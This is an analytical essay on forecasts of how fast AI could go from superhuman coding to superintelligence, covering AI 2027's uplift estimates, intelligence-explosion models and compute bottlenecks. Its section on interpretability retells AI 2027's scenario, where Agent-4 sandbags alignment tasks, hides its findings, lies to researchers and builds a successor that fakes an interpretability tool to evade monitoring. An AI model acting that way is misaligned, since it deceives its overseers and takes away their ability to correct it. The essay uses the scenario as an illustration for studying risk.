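The largest gain comes from concentrating compute on the best project. Today, giving one team all of the company's compute instead of a fifth might make that team only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With SCs, the team might go nearly five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that being able to concentrate compute this way speeds up the company's research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They estimate a further factor of 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, the same again from catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early, and 1.1 to 1.5 from more elaborate experiments. Blind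 spots shared by all copies might reduce the gain by up to a fifth. Together these factors give a speedup of 5.8 (90% range 3.4 to 10), which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 5.

The same method gives an uplift of 417 for an SAR, which AI 2027 rejects as too high. It accepts that this is also a reason to suspect that 5 is too high for an SC. For the SAR, it instead uses surveys in two ways.

One calculation begins with a staff that works 30 times as fast but has no more computing power. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because research at leading AI companies uses more compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Their formula gives 26%, but the difference is small. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7. They multiply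 this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best researcher, then reduce it because copies of one AI lack the diversity of a human staff. The resulting speedup is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

The other calculation uses an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, and estimated that AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average because about half of ordinary progress comes from computing power rather than software. They again multiply by 2.5 for better researchers, which gives 24.

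The agreement between 26 and 24 provides limited reassurance because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Also, when the five employees estimated each source of speed-up separately, their figures multiplied to an average of 14 instead of 5, which would raise the second estimate from 24 to 70.

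The later uplifts rest on even less evidence. The eight friends thought that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone's research taste matched the best employee's instead of the median employee's. A SIAR is two such median-to-best gaps above an SAR, so Kokotajlo and Lifland square 3.25, get about 10, and raise uplift from 25 to 250. For ASI they guess a further factor of 8. This assumes that taste keeps improving research at the same rate well beyond the human range. They see no sign of a ceiling among the best human researchers, which is a reasonable argument, but nobody has observed research taste that far above the best human's.

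The simulation does not vary any of these uplifts. If all of them were half as large, every step would take twice as long, and the ten months would become twenty. The published ranges omit this uncertainty, so they should be wider.

### The Amdahl's-law objection

Kwa's formula for uplift is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the rule to the forecast. AI research involves many tasks besides designing and running experiments, such as cleaning data, managing training runs and judging whether a model is any good. If AI doesn't help with tasks that make up 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times as fast, so an uplift of 250 or 2,000 is impossible.

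Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered that choosing better experiments can make up for slow ones. The critic replied that this works if progress is the product of two factors, but that real research has many parts, and doing one very well does not always make up for doing another badly. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill that AI might learn late.

A commenter gave a better answer, based on the definition of an SAR as an AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast. Even the awkward 1% of tasks then goes 30 times as fast, which raises the ceiling on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. An AI that could not do those tasks would not yet be an SAR. The critic accepted that the objection had rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones, but still suspected that getting from SC to SAR would take longer than forecast, or that an SC would help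 less than forecast.

That is still a serious objection. If an SC gave an uplift of 2 instead of 5, SC to SAR would take about nine months instead of five. If the step needed 15 human-years, the top of the range for the harder cases, it would take a year and a half. With both changes, it would take about two years and nine months. All of the extra time would come while AI could write code but people still had to direct the research. A delay at that stage would probably be good for anyone hoping to use AI to study AI safely.

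Computing power is a separate bottleneck, even for an SAR. The commenter thought much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful, but still found the forecast's uplifts too high. They also thought the human-only times were somewhat too long. Overall, they expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

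The critic also objected to the number of guesses that build on one another, especially in the step from SIAR to ASI. One of the forecasters conceded that the supplement had not properly justified the claim that skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. The claim affects only the last two months of the forecast, but anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous through skill at persuasion or military strategy must rely on it to use the forecast.

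### What interpretability does in the story

In the scenario, human checking is already too slow when the SC arrives. Agent-3 becomes an SC in March 2027, and by April people need several days to double-check one day of its work. OpenBrain's safety team understands a few of the circuits that Agent-3 uses to retrieve knowledge but is far from understanding the whole system. The team also builds probes, detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour, to flag internal activity that resembles plotting or deception.

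In September, six months after the SC, the probes suggest that Agent-4, the story's SAR, often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The team also finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. But the probes are known to raise false alarms, and the team cannot rule out that every alarm about Agent-4 is false. The interpretability finding isn't validated well enough to settle what the company should do.

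In October, a committee of company and government representatives considers whether to keep using Agent-4, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then works out how its own mind operates, and when people ask about this research, it claims that it is too complicated for them to understand.

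In November, Agent-4 uses what it has learned to build Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Agent-5 then supplies a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By the end of December, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. This is nine months after the superhuman coder and only about three months after the probes detected warning signs.

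In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. They isolate copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks, ask each the same questions about its interpretability research, and get contradictory answers. They then use Agent-4's known lies to train a better lie detector; companies had ignored earlier detectors because they raised many false alarms. The researchers find that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and had hidden its discoveries so that it could control its successor, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

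OpenBrain then relies mostly on a new system it builds, Safer-1, rather than on interpretability. Safer-1 reasons in readable English, so people can see when it is plotting. Its uplift is only 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. By January 2028, researchers have used it to develop an aligned successor.

The plot is an illustration, not evidence that events would go this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4 at all, which would leave no time for validation. But the story also assumes that the leading AIs no longer reason in English by then, and they think misalignment would be much easier to notice if the AIs still did. The probes might then matter less, because the team could check the probes' alarms against what the AI had written.

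### The start date and the pace so far

Some of the best-known criticism of AI 2027 concerns the date of the SC and does not affect the calculation of the time from SC to ASI. The blogger titotal criticised the companion timelines model, particularly its assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. AI Futures Project defended the general approach but dropped one of its arguments for that assumption. It also conceded that a graph it had publicised was not typical of the model's results, and Kokotajlo and colleagues later replaced the corresponding graph in the scenario.

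The forecasters have also moved the date later. A May 2025 note on Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast gave somewhat longer timelines, and a revision that July made the median a year and a half later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), which introduces the successor model, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. A major reason is that the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before that point.

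This revision changes the timelines, but it should also reduce confidence in the takeoff estimate. The old timelines model raised uplift smoothly from its present level to its level at the SC, so overestimating uplift at the SC would have made modeled progress too fast both in the years before the SC and in the months after it.

AI Futures Project judged that real progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 70–90%. AI 2027 puts the SC about 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the SC would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. At 70–90%, it would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. These dates come from simple scaling, and the forecasters' own models give a wider range.

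Such comparisons test the run-up to the SC, not the takeoff. A scenario could be right about 2025 and 2026 and still be badly wrong about how much work separates an SC from an SAR, or how much an SAR would speed up research. A slower run-up also doesn't mean that takeoff will be proportionally slower. No one can directly check any of the takeoff forecast's inputs until an SC exists, and the first they could check is the uplift of 5.

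## Does progress speed up or run down once research is automated?

AI 2027's takeoff forecast accounts for diminishing returns to research mostly by intuition, while another group of models treats them as the main question. Once AI does all AI research, better AI does more research, which improves AI further. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and otherwise runs down.

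### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

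But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though progress would reach some physical limit first.

These cases differ in r, the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles, as in Davidson's compute-centric model. It is about 0.6 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. Eth and Davidson measure software broadly, so an improvement that makes AI smarter counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would.

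The condition for acceleration follows from Davidson's equation for software, where S is now the level of software in this broad sense and Q, the total research done so far, replaces total spending:

S = k × Q^r

When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the research done each month is proportional to S:

dQ/dt = c × S

Here k and c are constants. The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of Q, or r × c × S/Q. Since Q is proportional to S^(1/r), this means that

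growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling is faster than the last if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Small differences in r can greatly change how long progress takes. Suppose dangerous AI is twelve software doublings away and the first takes two months. All twelve would take about 7 months at r = 2, about 14 months at r = 1.2, and about 16.5 years at r = 0.7. All three values of r are within the range that Eth and Davidson consider reasonable.

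This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research in a month. In practice, researchers get in each other's way and have to share computing power. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* accounts for this with a parameter p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel research labour suddenly doubles. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). Their central estimate for p is 0.3, so doubling the workforce makes progress only 23% faster.

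| r | Twelve doublings, p = 1 | Twelve doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 14 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 16.5 years | 3.4 years |

Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down much more gradually. The gap between the fastest and slowest cases shrinks from a factor of about thirty to about three. An unusual value of r is therefore not enough on its own to support a forecast of a takeoff lasting weeks or decades.

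Software can also keep improving quickly while progress runs down. If r is 0.7, p is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. They guess that this is similar to the current yearly improvement from hardware and software combined, though in this case the AI would already be able to do all AI research.

### Evidence about r

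Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The first five of these estimates come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
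| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. Eth and Davidson divided the median algorithm's 28% annual improvement by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They give the most weight to image recognition, which is closest to today's leading AI and has the best data.

None of these figures measures r for a software intelligence explosion. They mostly leave out new capabilities, as well as improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting. Including them brings Eth and Davidson's estimate to between 1 and 4. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, which may explain much of their success. With computing power fixed, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

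Davidson and Houlden start from the same image-recognition figure and adjust it in five steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
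| Returns get worse by about 2030 as the easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1. The median depends on each of these adjustments. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying r by 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and choose 2. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other steps in proportion, the median would have been about 1.0. The evidence is much too weak to settle whether r is above or below 1.

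AI could also speed up its own development by improving hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate r at about 4 for chip technology. They give the software loop alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, rising to 75% if AI also designs better chips and to 90% if robots also build the chip factories. The r values of the loops roughly add together, so better chips could revive software progress if it ran down, although chips take longer to make than algorithms. An r below 1 for software would probably lengthen the interval before AI became dangerous, but it would not make it endless.

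### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They think this starting point is closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC) than to its superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because the AIs are only as good as the people they replace. They keep computing power constant and assume that nobody pauses progress, even to let people understand what the AI has found, so their results include no time for validation.

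Each run draws four inputs from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the returns to parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Surveys of researchers suggest that automating research would initially speed up progress by a factor of 10 to 28. In a simple formula, having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making them think thirty times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements.

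The least certain input is how much more efficient AI training can become. They guess that training the first such AI will take about 10^28 computations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient by matching people. They think it could improve by another four to ten orders of magnitude, because the brain gets little data for its size, spends much of its time on irrelevant things, and evolved under physical constraints that software does not share. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as one year of progress. The total gain would be far larger than any measured gain in training efficiency.

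The simulation starts with an assumed recent software doubling time of three months and divides it by the initial speed-up. At the median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. At each step, the simulation doubles the software level, calculates the next doubling time from r and p, and lowers r slightly so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

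| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of compressing it into a year | Chance of compressing it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The feedback loop has little net effect on the one-year results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to progress at six times its recent pace. Their range for the initial speed-up implies a 60% chance of reaching that pace on the first day. Fitting ten years into one requires twenty times the recent pace, which has a 17% chance on the first day. The simulation produces almost exactly the same probabilities, because the runs that accelerate are roughly offset by those that slow down or reach the limits.

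The loop matters more over four months. Compressing three years of progress into that time takes eighteen times the recent pace. The initial speed-up alone provides that in only 21% of cases, compared with 41% in the simulation. The initial speed-up is therefore the first thing to examine if one doubts the 57%, while r is the thing to examine if the concern is a takeoff of a few months.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate such progress with a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what six years of it would produce. A company would go from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts to 30 million, thinking four times as fast as before. The gap between each AI and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and the median one. This exceeds the threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is twice that gap. The chance of making those six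 years of progress in one year must lie between the 18% and 57% in the table.

Davidson and Houlden say the results should be read to at most one significant figure. They represent AI as a single number and do not model how it would make any particular discovery. A new kind of AI could make progress much faster than they allow, and the present kind could stall soon after automating research. However, real companies would probably keep adding chips. In a version where AI's help builds up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though they attribute the increase to more favourable values for r and the limits. They put the chance of a takeoff faster than AI 2027's median scenario at about 20%.

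### Experiments need computing power

In Davidson's compute-centric model, a shortage of computing power for experiments can limit research. This limit matters more in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips stays fixed.

Epoch AI made this objection precise with the CES production function that Davidson used for partial automation. If labour is unlimited and compute is fixed, the pace of research approaches a ceiling:

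maximum speed-up = a^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight of compute in research, and ρ is negative, as in Davidson's best guess. For American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4. At that value, if compute and labour have equal weight, research can never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many AIs take part. With the same weights, the limit is 32 times today's speed at ρ = −0.2, and there is no limit at ρ = 0.

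Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise production around whichever input has become cheap, and AIs that think quickly might reorganise research within weeks.

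His best reply, I think, would be to the premise that a fixed number of chips means a fixed number of experiments.

More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same hardware. Over the past decade, algorithms have kept improving even though the number of experiments close in size to the largest models that the world could run has fallen. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of them because the largest models grow too.

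Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. His later simulation with Houlden sets ρ to zero, a value he had called probably a bit too high, so it may somewhat overestimate the speed of progress.

The ceiling also depends on the assumption that compute and labour have equal weight today. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 6 if the weight of compute is a half, 32 if it is a quarter, and 2 if it is three quarters. Nobody has good measurements of ρ or the weight of compute for AI research.

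*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well labour replaces compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If one input can easily replace the other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the strength of this response. If σ is above 1, limited compute does not cap progress. If σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion can happen only if research gets easier as software improves, in which case a fixed human staff could have caused one without AI.

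The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions about the bottleneck, depending on how compute is measured. Using raw compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck. Using the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest models, the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

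We cannot tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. That is a ratio of research to training compute of nine to one, where Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The two ratios may be based on different definitions of experiments, but the gap between them is very large.

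Compute could also limit progress if new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, because AI could discover excellent algorithms and still lack the chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. However, this difference may exist only because companies were building larger models and looking for methods to suit them. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

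### Retraining, data and politics

A new training method does nothing until someone trains a model with it, and the largest models take months to train. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software would at first double about five times during a two-month training run. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers can cut its length to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

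Davidson and Houlden test the effect of training time by using up one extra doubling of software each time the pace of progress doubles. This changes the probabilities in their results by at most two percentage points. The test is limited, though, because they assume that their initial speed-up already allows for training time. If it does not, progress in the first few months would be slower than they predict. Prompting and the tools around a model could still improve during that time, because such improvements need little or no retraining.

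Progress in data might be harder to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues report an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as filtering out poor text or paying experts to write training tasks. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain. AI could help create new tasks, but this is easier where a computer can check the answers.

Automating research might make AI improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, but slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress could also come in spurts, because some gains run out. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Once AI has made such gains, the parts of research it cannot improve will limit the rate of progress. Narrow acceleration would lengthen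 the interval between research-capable and dangerous AI, because AI could do much of AI research well before it had the broader skills that might make it dangerous. But narrow research might also lead to a way for AI to learn from much less data, and the broader skills could then follow quickly.

Slow adoption in the rest of the economy matters less to an AI company that uses its own systems for research, though it would still reduce the revenue that pays for more chips. Political opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Both slow the growth of computing power, but the software models already assume no such growth.

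### How strong the loop is now

Although people still do much of AI research, the loop already exists in a weaker form. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

r × (gain in research effort per gain in AI capability) × (gain in AI capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

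In this formula, r covers all the inputs to research, including compute. It is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those points also double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

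The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable uplift. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold uplift. If research productivity as a whole had risen that much, the gain would be about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the reported uplift is very likely too high. If research productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% per point.

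This conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that all software improvements together raise algorithmic efficiency tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the current gain could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the current gain would be 19% per point.

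The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Earlier forecasts were cautious. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8%.

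The tasks that AI still cannot do are holding the loop back, so a loop that is weak today could be strong once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate how strong, although it relies on data from 2023. They suggest that one point on the index is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. If running AI researchers took up half of a company's research budget, each point would add about 7.5–15% to its research effort, which at r = 1 is at or below the threshold. If it took up the whole budget, each point would add 15–30%. Whether the loop could sustain itself would therefore depend largely on how much of the budget still had to go to experiments.

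## How long does the AI Futures Model give?

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the median run of the AI Futures Model took about five years to go from an Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence (ASI). Lifland himself expected about two years, and Daniel Kokotajlo about a year and a half. These figures date from around the model's release in December 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since revised both the model and its inputs.

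The model follows the feedback loop from the present, when people still do much of the research, until AI approaches the limits of intelligence. The company keeps adding chips throughout. Research taste is central to the model, and AI Futures Project expects better taste to be the main cause of any software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden instead convert every improvement in AI into a number of extra parallel workers, which AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit.

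### Three stages

The first stage ends when the AC arrives. The December version estimates when this will happen from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The modeller extrapolates the trend and guesses the horizon an AC needs. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's help with research. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to come faster than the last. The argument for this is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

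In the second stage, AI writes all the code while people still choose many of the experiments. AI replaces the researchers with the worst research taste first. The model averages the taste of everyone who remains, so the gain is small until AI overtakes the better researchers. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. The last is very uncertain, as the modellers' 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the present pace.

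Once the SAR exists, AI does all the research. Some runs reach ASI within months, while in others the intelligence explosion dies out and the company needs more chips to reach ASI.

The same equations apply in all three stages:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Kwa's equation. Experiment throughput is a CES function of coding labour and computing power. The median ρ is −0.155, within the range that Davidson considered likely, so limited computing power caps the speed of research, but the cap is fairly high. Taste multiplies throughput, so an AI that picks experiments twice as well doubles the speed of research on the same chips.

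### The taste-only singularity

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and further gains in coding no longer matter. Progress then depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of uplift takes less time than the one before, which AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity.

Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With fixed chips, only better software can raise effective compute, so taste is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the equation above gives

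growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The length of each doubling of uplift, as a multiple of the one before, is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In Lifland's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, which makes b about 1.2. Taste doesn't improve fast enough to sustain the growth rate of software, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. Doubling taste takes about four doublings of software, though, and each of those slows software growth by only 4% or 5%.

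More chips can make up for this slowdown because they raise effective compute, which improves taste, and allow more experiments. Experiment compute has an exponent of 0.65 in the model, so once coding labour is plentiful, doubling the chips multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^(0.248 + 0.65), or about 1.9. At these values, one doubling of chips offsets the slowdown from about 13 doublings of software. A run without a taste-only singularity can still reach ASI fairly quickly if the company keeps buying chips at a good rate.

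In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland expects growth in computing power to slow a lot during the 2030s. That growth would therefore do less to speed up a slow takeoff if the AC arrived in 2035 than if it arrived in 2028.

### How fast taste improves

The most important input for takeoff is the taste slope, which sets how much AI's research taste rises as effective compute grows. The model measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers. Lifland's median for the slope was 2.1 and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. Lifland wrote on AI Futures Project's blog in April 2026 that this difference was the biggest cause of their disagreement about takeoff. With all of Kokotajlo's median inputs, going from AC to ASI took one year. Changing only the slope to Lifland's value lengthened that to 1.75 years.

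The slope matters so much because it affects both how much effective compute must grow and how fast it grows. Lifland assumed in December that the best researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so its taste must be worth 3.7², or about 14, times the best researcher's. At Lifland's slope, getting from SAR to SIAR takes about 15 doublings of effective compute, a 40,000-fold increase. At Kokotajlo's, it takes fewer than 11 doublings, or about a 1,600-fold increase. This calculation ignores the limits of intelligence, which the full model includes. Kokotajlo's higher slope also raises m above β, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

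Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast AI improves at research taste. AI Futures Project estimated this slope from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various other measures. This is better than a bare guess, but it assumes that taste improves like those other skills.

The assumption that taste keeps gaining value at the same rate is also doubtful far above the human range. A survey of 12 people suggested that each standard deviation of taste adds about as much among the best researchers as it does lower down. That supports the assumption up to about three standard deviations above the median, but a SIAR is about nine above it.

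Averaging taste across a company may be wrong too. A few senior people choose the research directions for everyone else, so a company may already get much of the benefit of its best researchers' taste. Replacing the other researchers with AIs whose taste matches the best would then add less than the model implies.

### The model's output and its authors' views

Lifland published the model's results alongside what he believed after considering everything he thought it left out:

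| AC to ASI, December 2025 | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | 2 years |

The five-year median is consistent with the percentages, since only 43% of runs finish within three years. It is taken over many runs with different inputs, including some in which progress nearly stalls, so it is not comparable with the one year for Kokotajlo above, which comes from a single run with every input at its median.

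Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model gives, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. AI could help design and manufacture chips and expand the industries that supply them. These changes take longer than software improvements, so he raises the chance of a takeoff under one year by only four percentage points but the chance of one under three years by 17. He thinks these changes would often be enough to reach ASI within three years even without a taste-only singularity.

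He also expects companies to change what they work on. With a vast supply of AI labour and limited chips, they could favour research that needs a lot of thinking and few large experiments. The model assumes that the mix of research stays as it is now.

Lifland acknowledges that unknown limitations and mistakes in the model probably point toward a slower takeoff, but he thinks the reasons to expect a faster one are stronger. He adjusted the date of the AC in the other direction, moving his median later, from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. The argument about hardware seems sound, since hardware research speeds up takeoff in Davidson's model, which includes it. But the size of the takeoff adjustment, which takes three years off the median, is a judgement.

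Kokotajlo likewise moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when the AC will arrive, and in December he expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge over the following year. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than better measurements of any input.

Both of Lifland's distributions have a long tail. He told AXRP that his 80th percentile for the time from AC to ASI was about ten years, or perhaps a bit more. His median time from AC to TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was about 1.25 years, although his median dates for the two milestones were three years apart. The two figures differ because the distributions are skewed, as with the stages of AI 2027's forecast.

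### Why it is slower than AI 2027

In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling of uplift took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. With Lifland's December inputs, doubling times shrink at least that quickly from taste alone in only 17% of the new model's runs, and shrink at all in 38%. The chance that getting from a superhuman coder (SC) to ASI takes no longer than AI 2027's median is also 38%, but this is a separate result that includes the effects of rising compute and better coding.

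AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to how fast AI's research taste improves. Both models estimate the gap between the best and the median researcher, and the new one is fairly optimistic about how slowly ideas get harder to find. But AI 2027 had no direct estimate of how fast taste improves, so it inferred the returns to research from a guess at how long people would need to get from an SC to an SAR. The new model instead uses AI's progress on other skills, which gives a less aggressive estimate.

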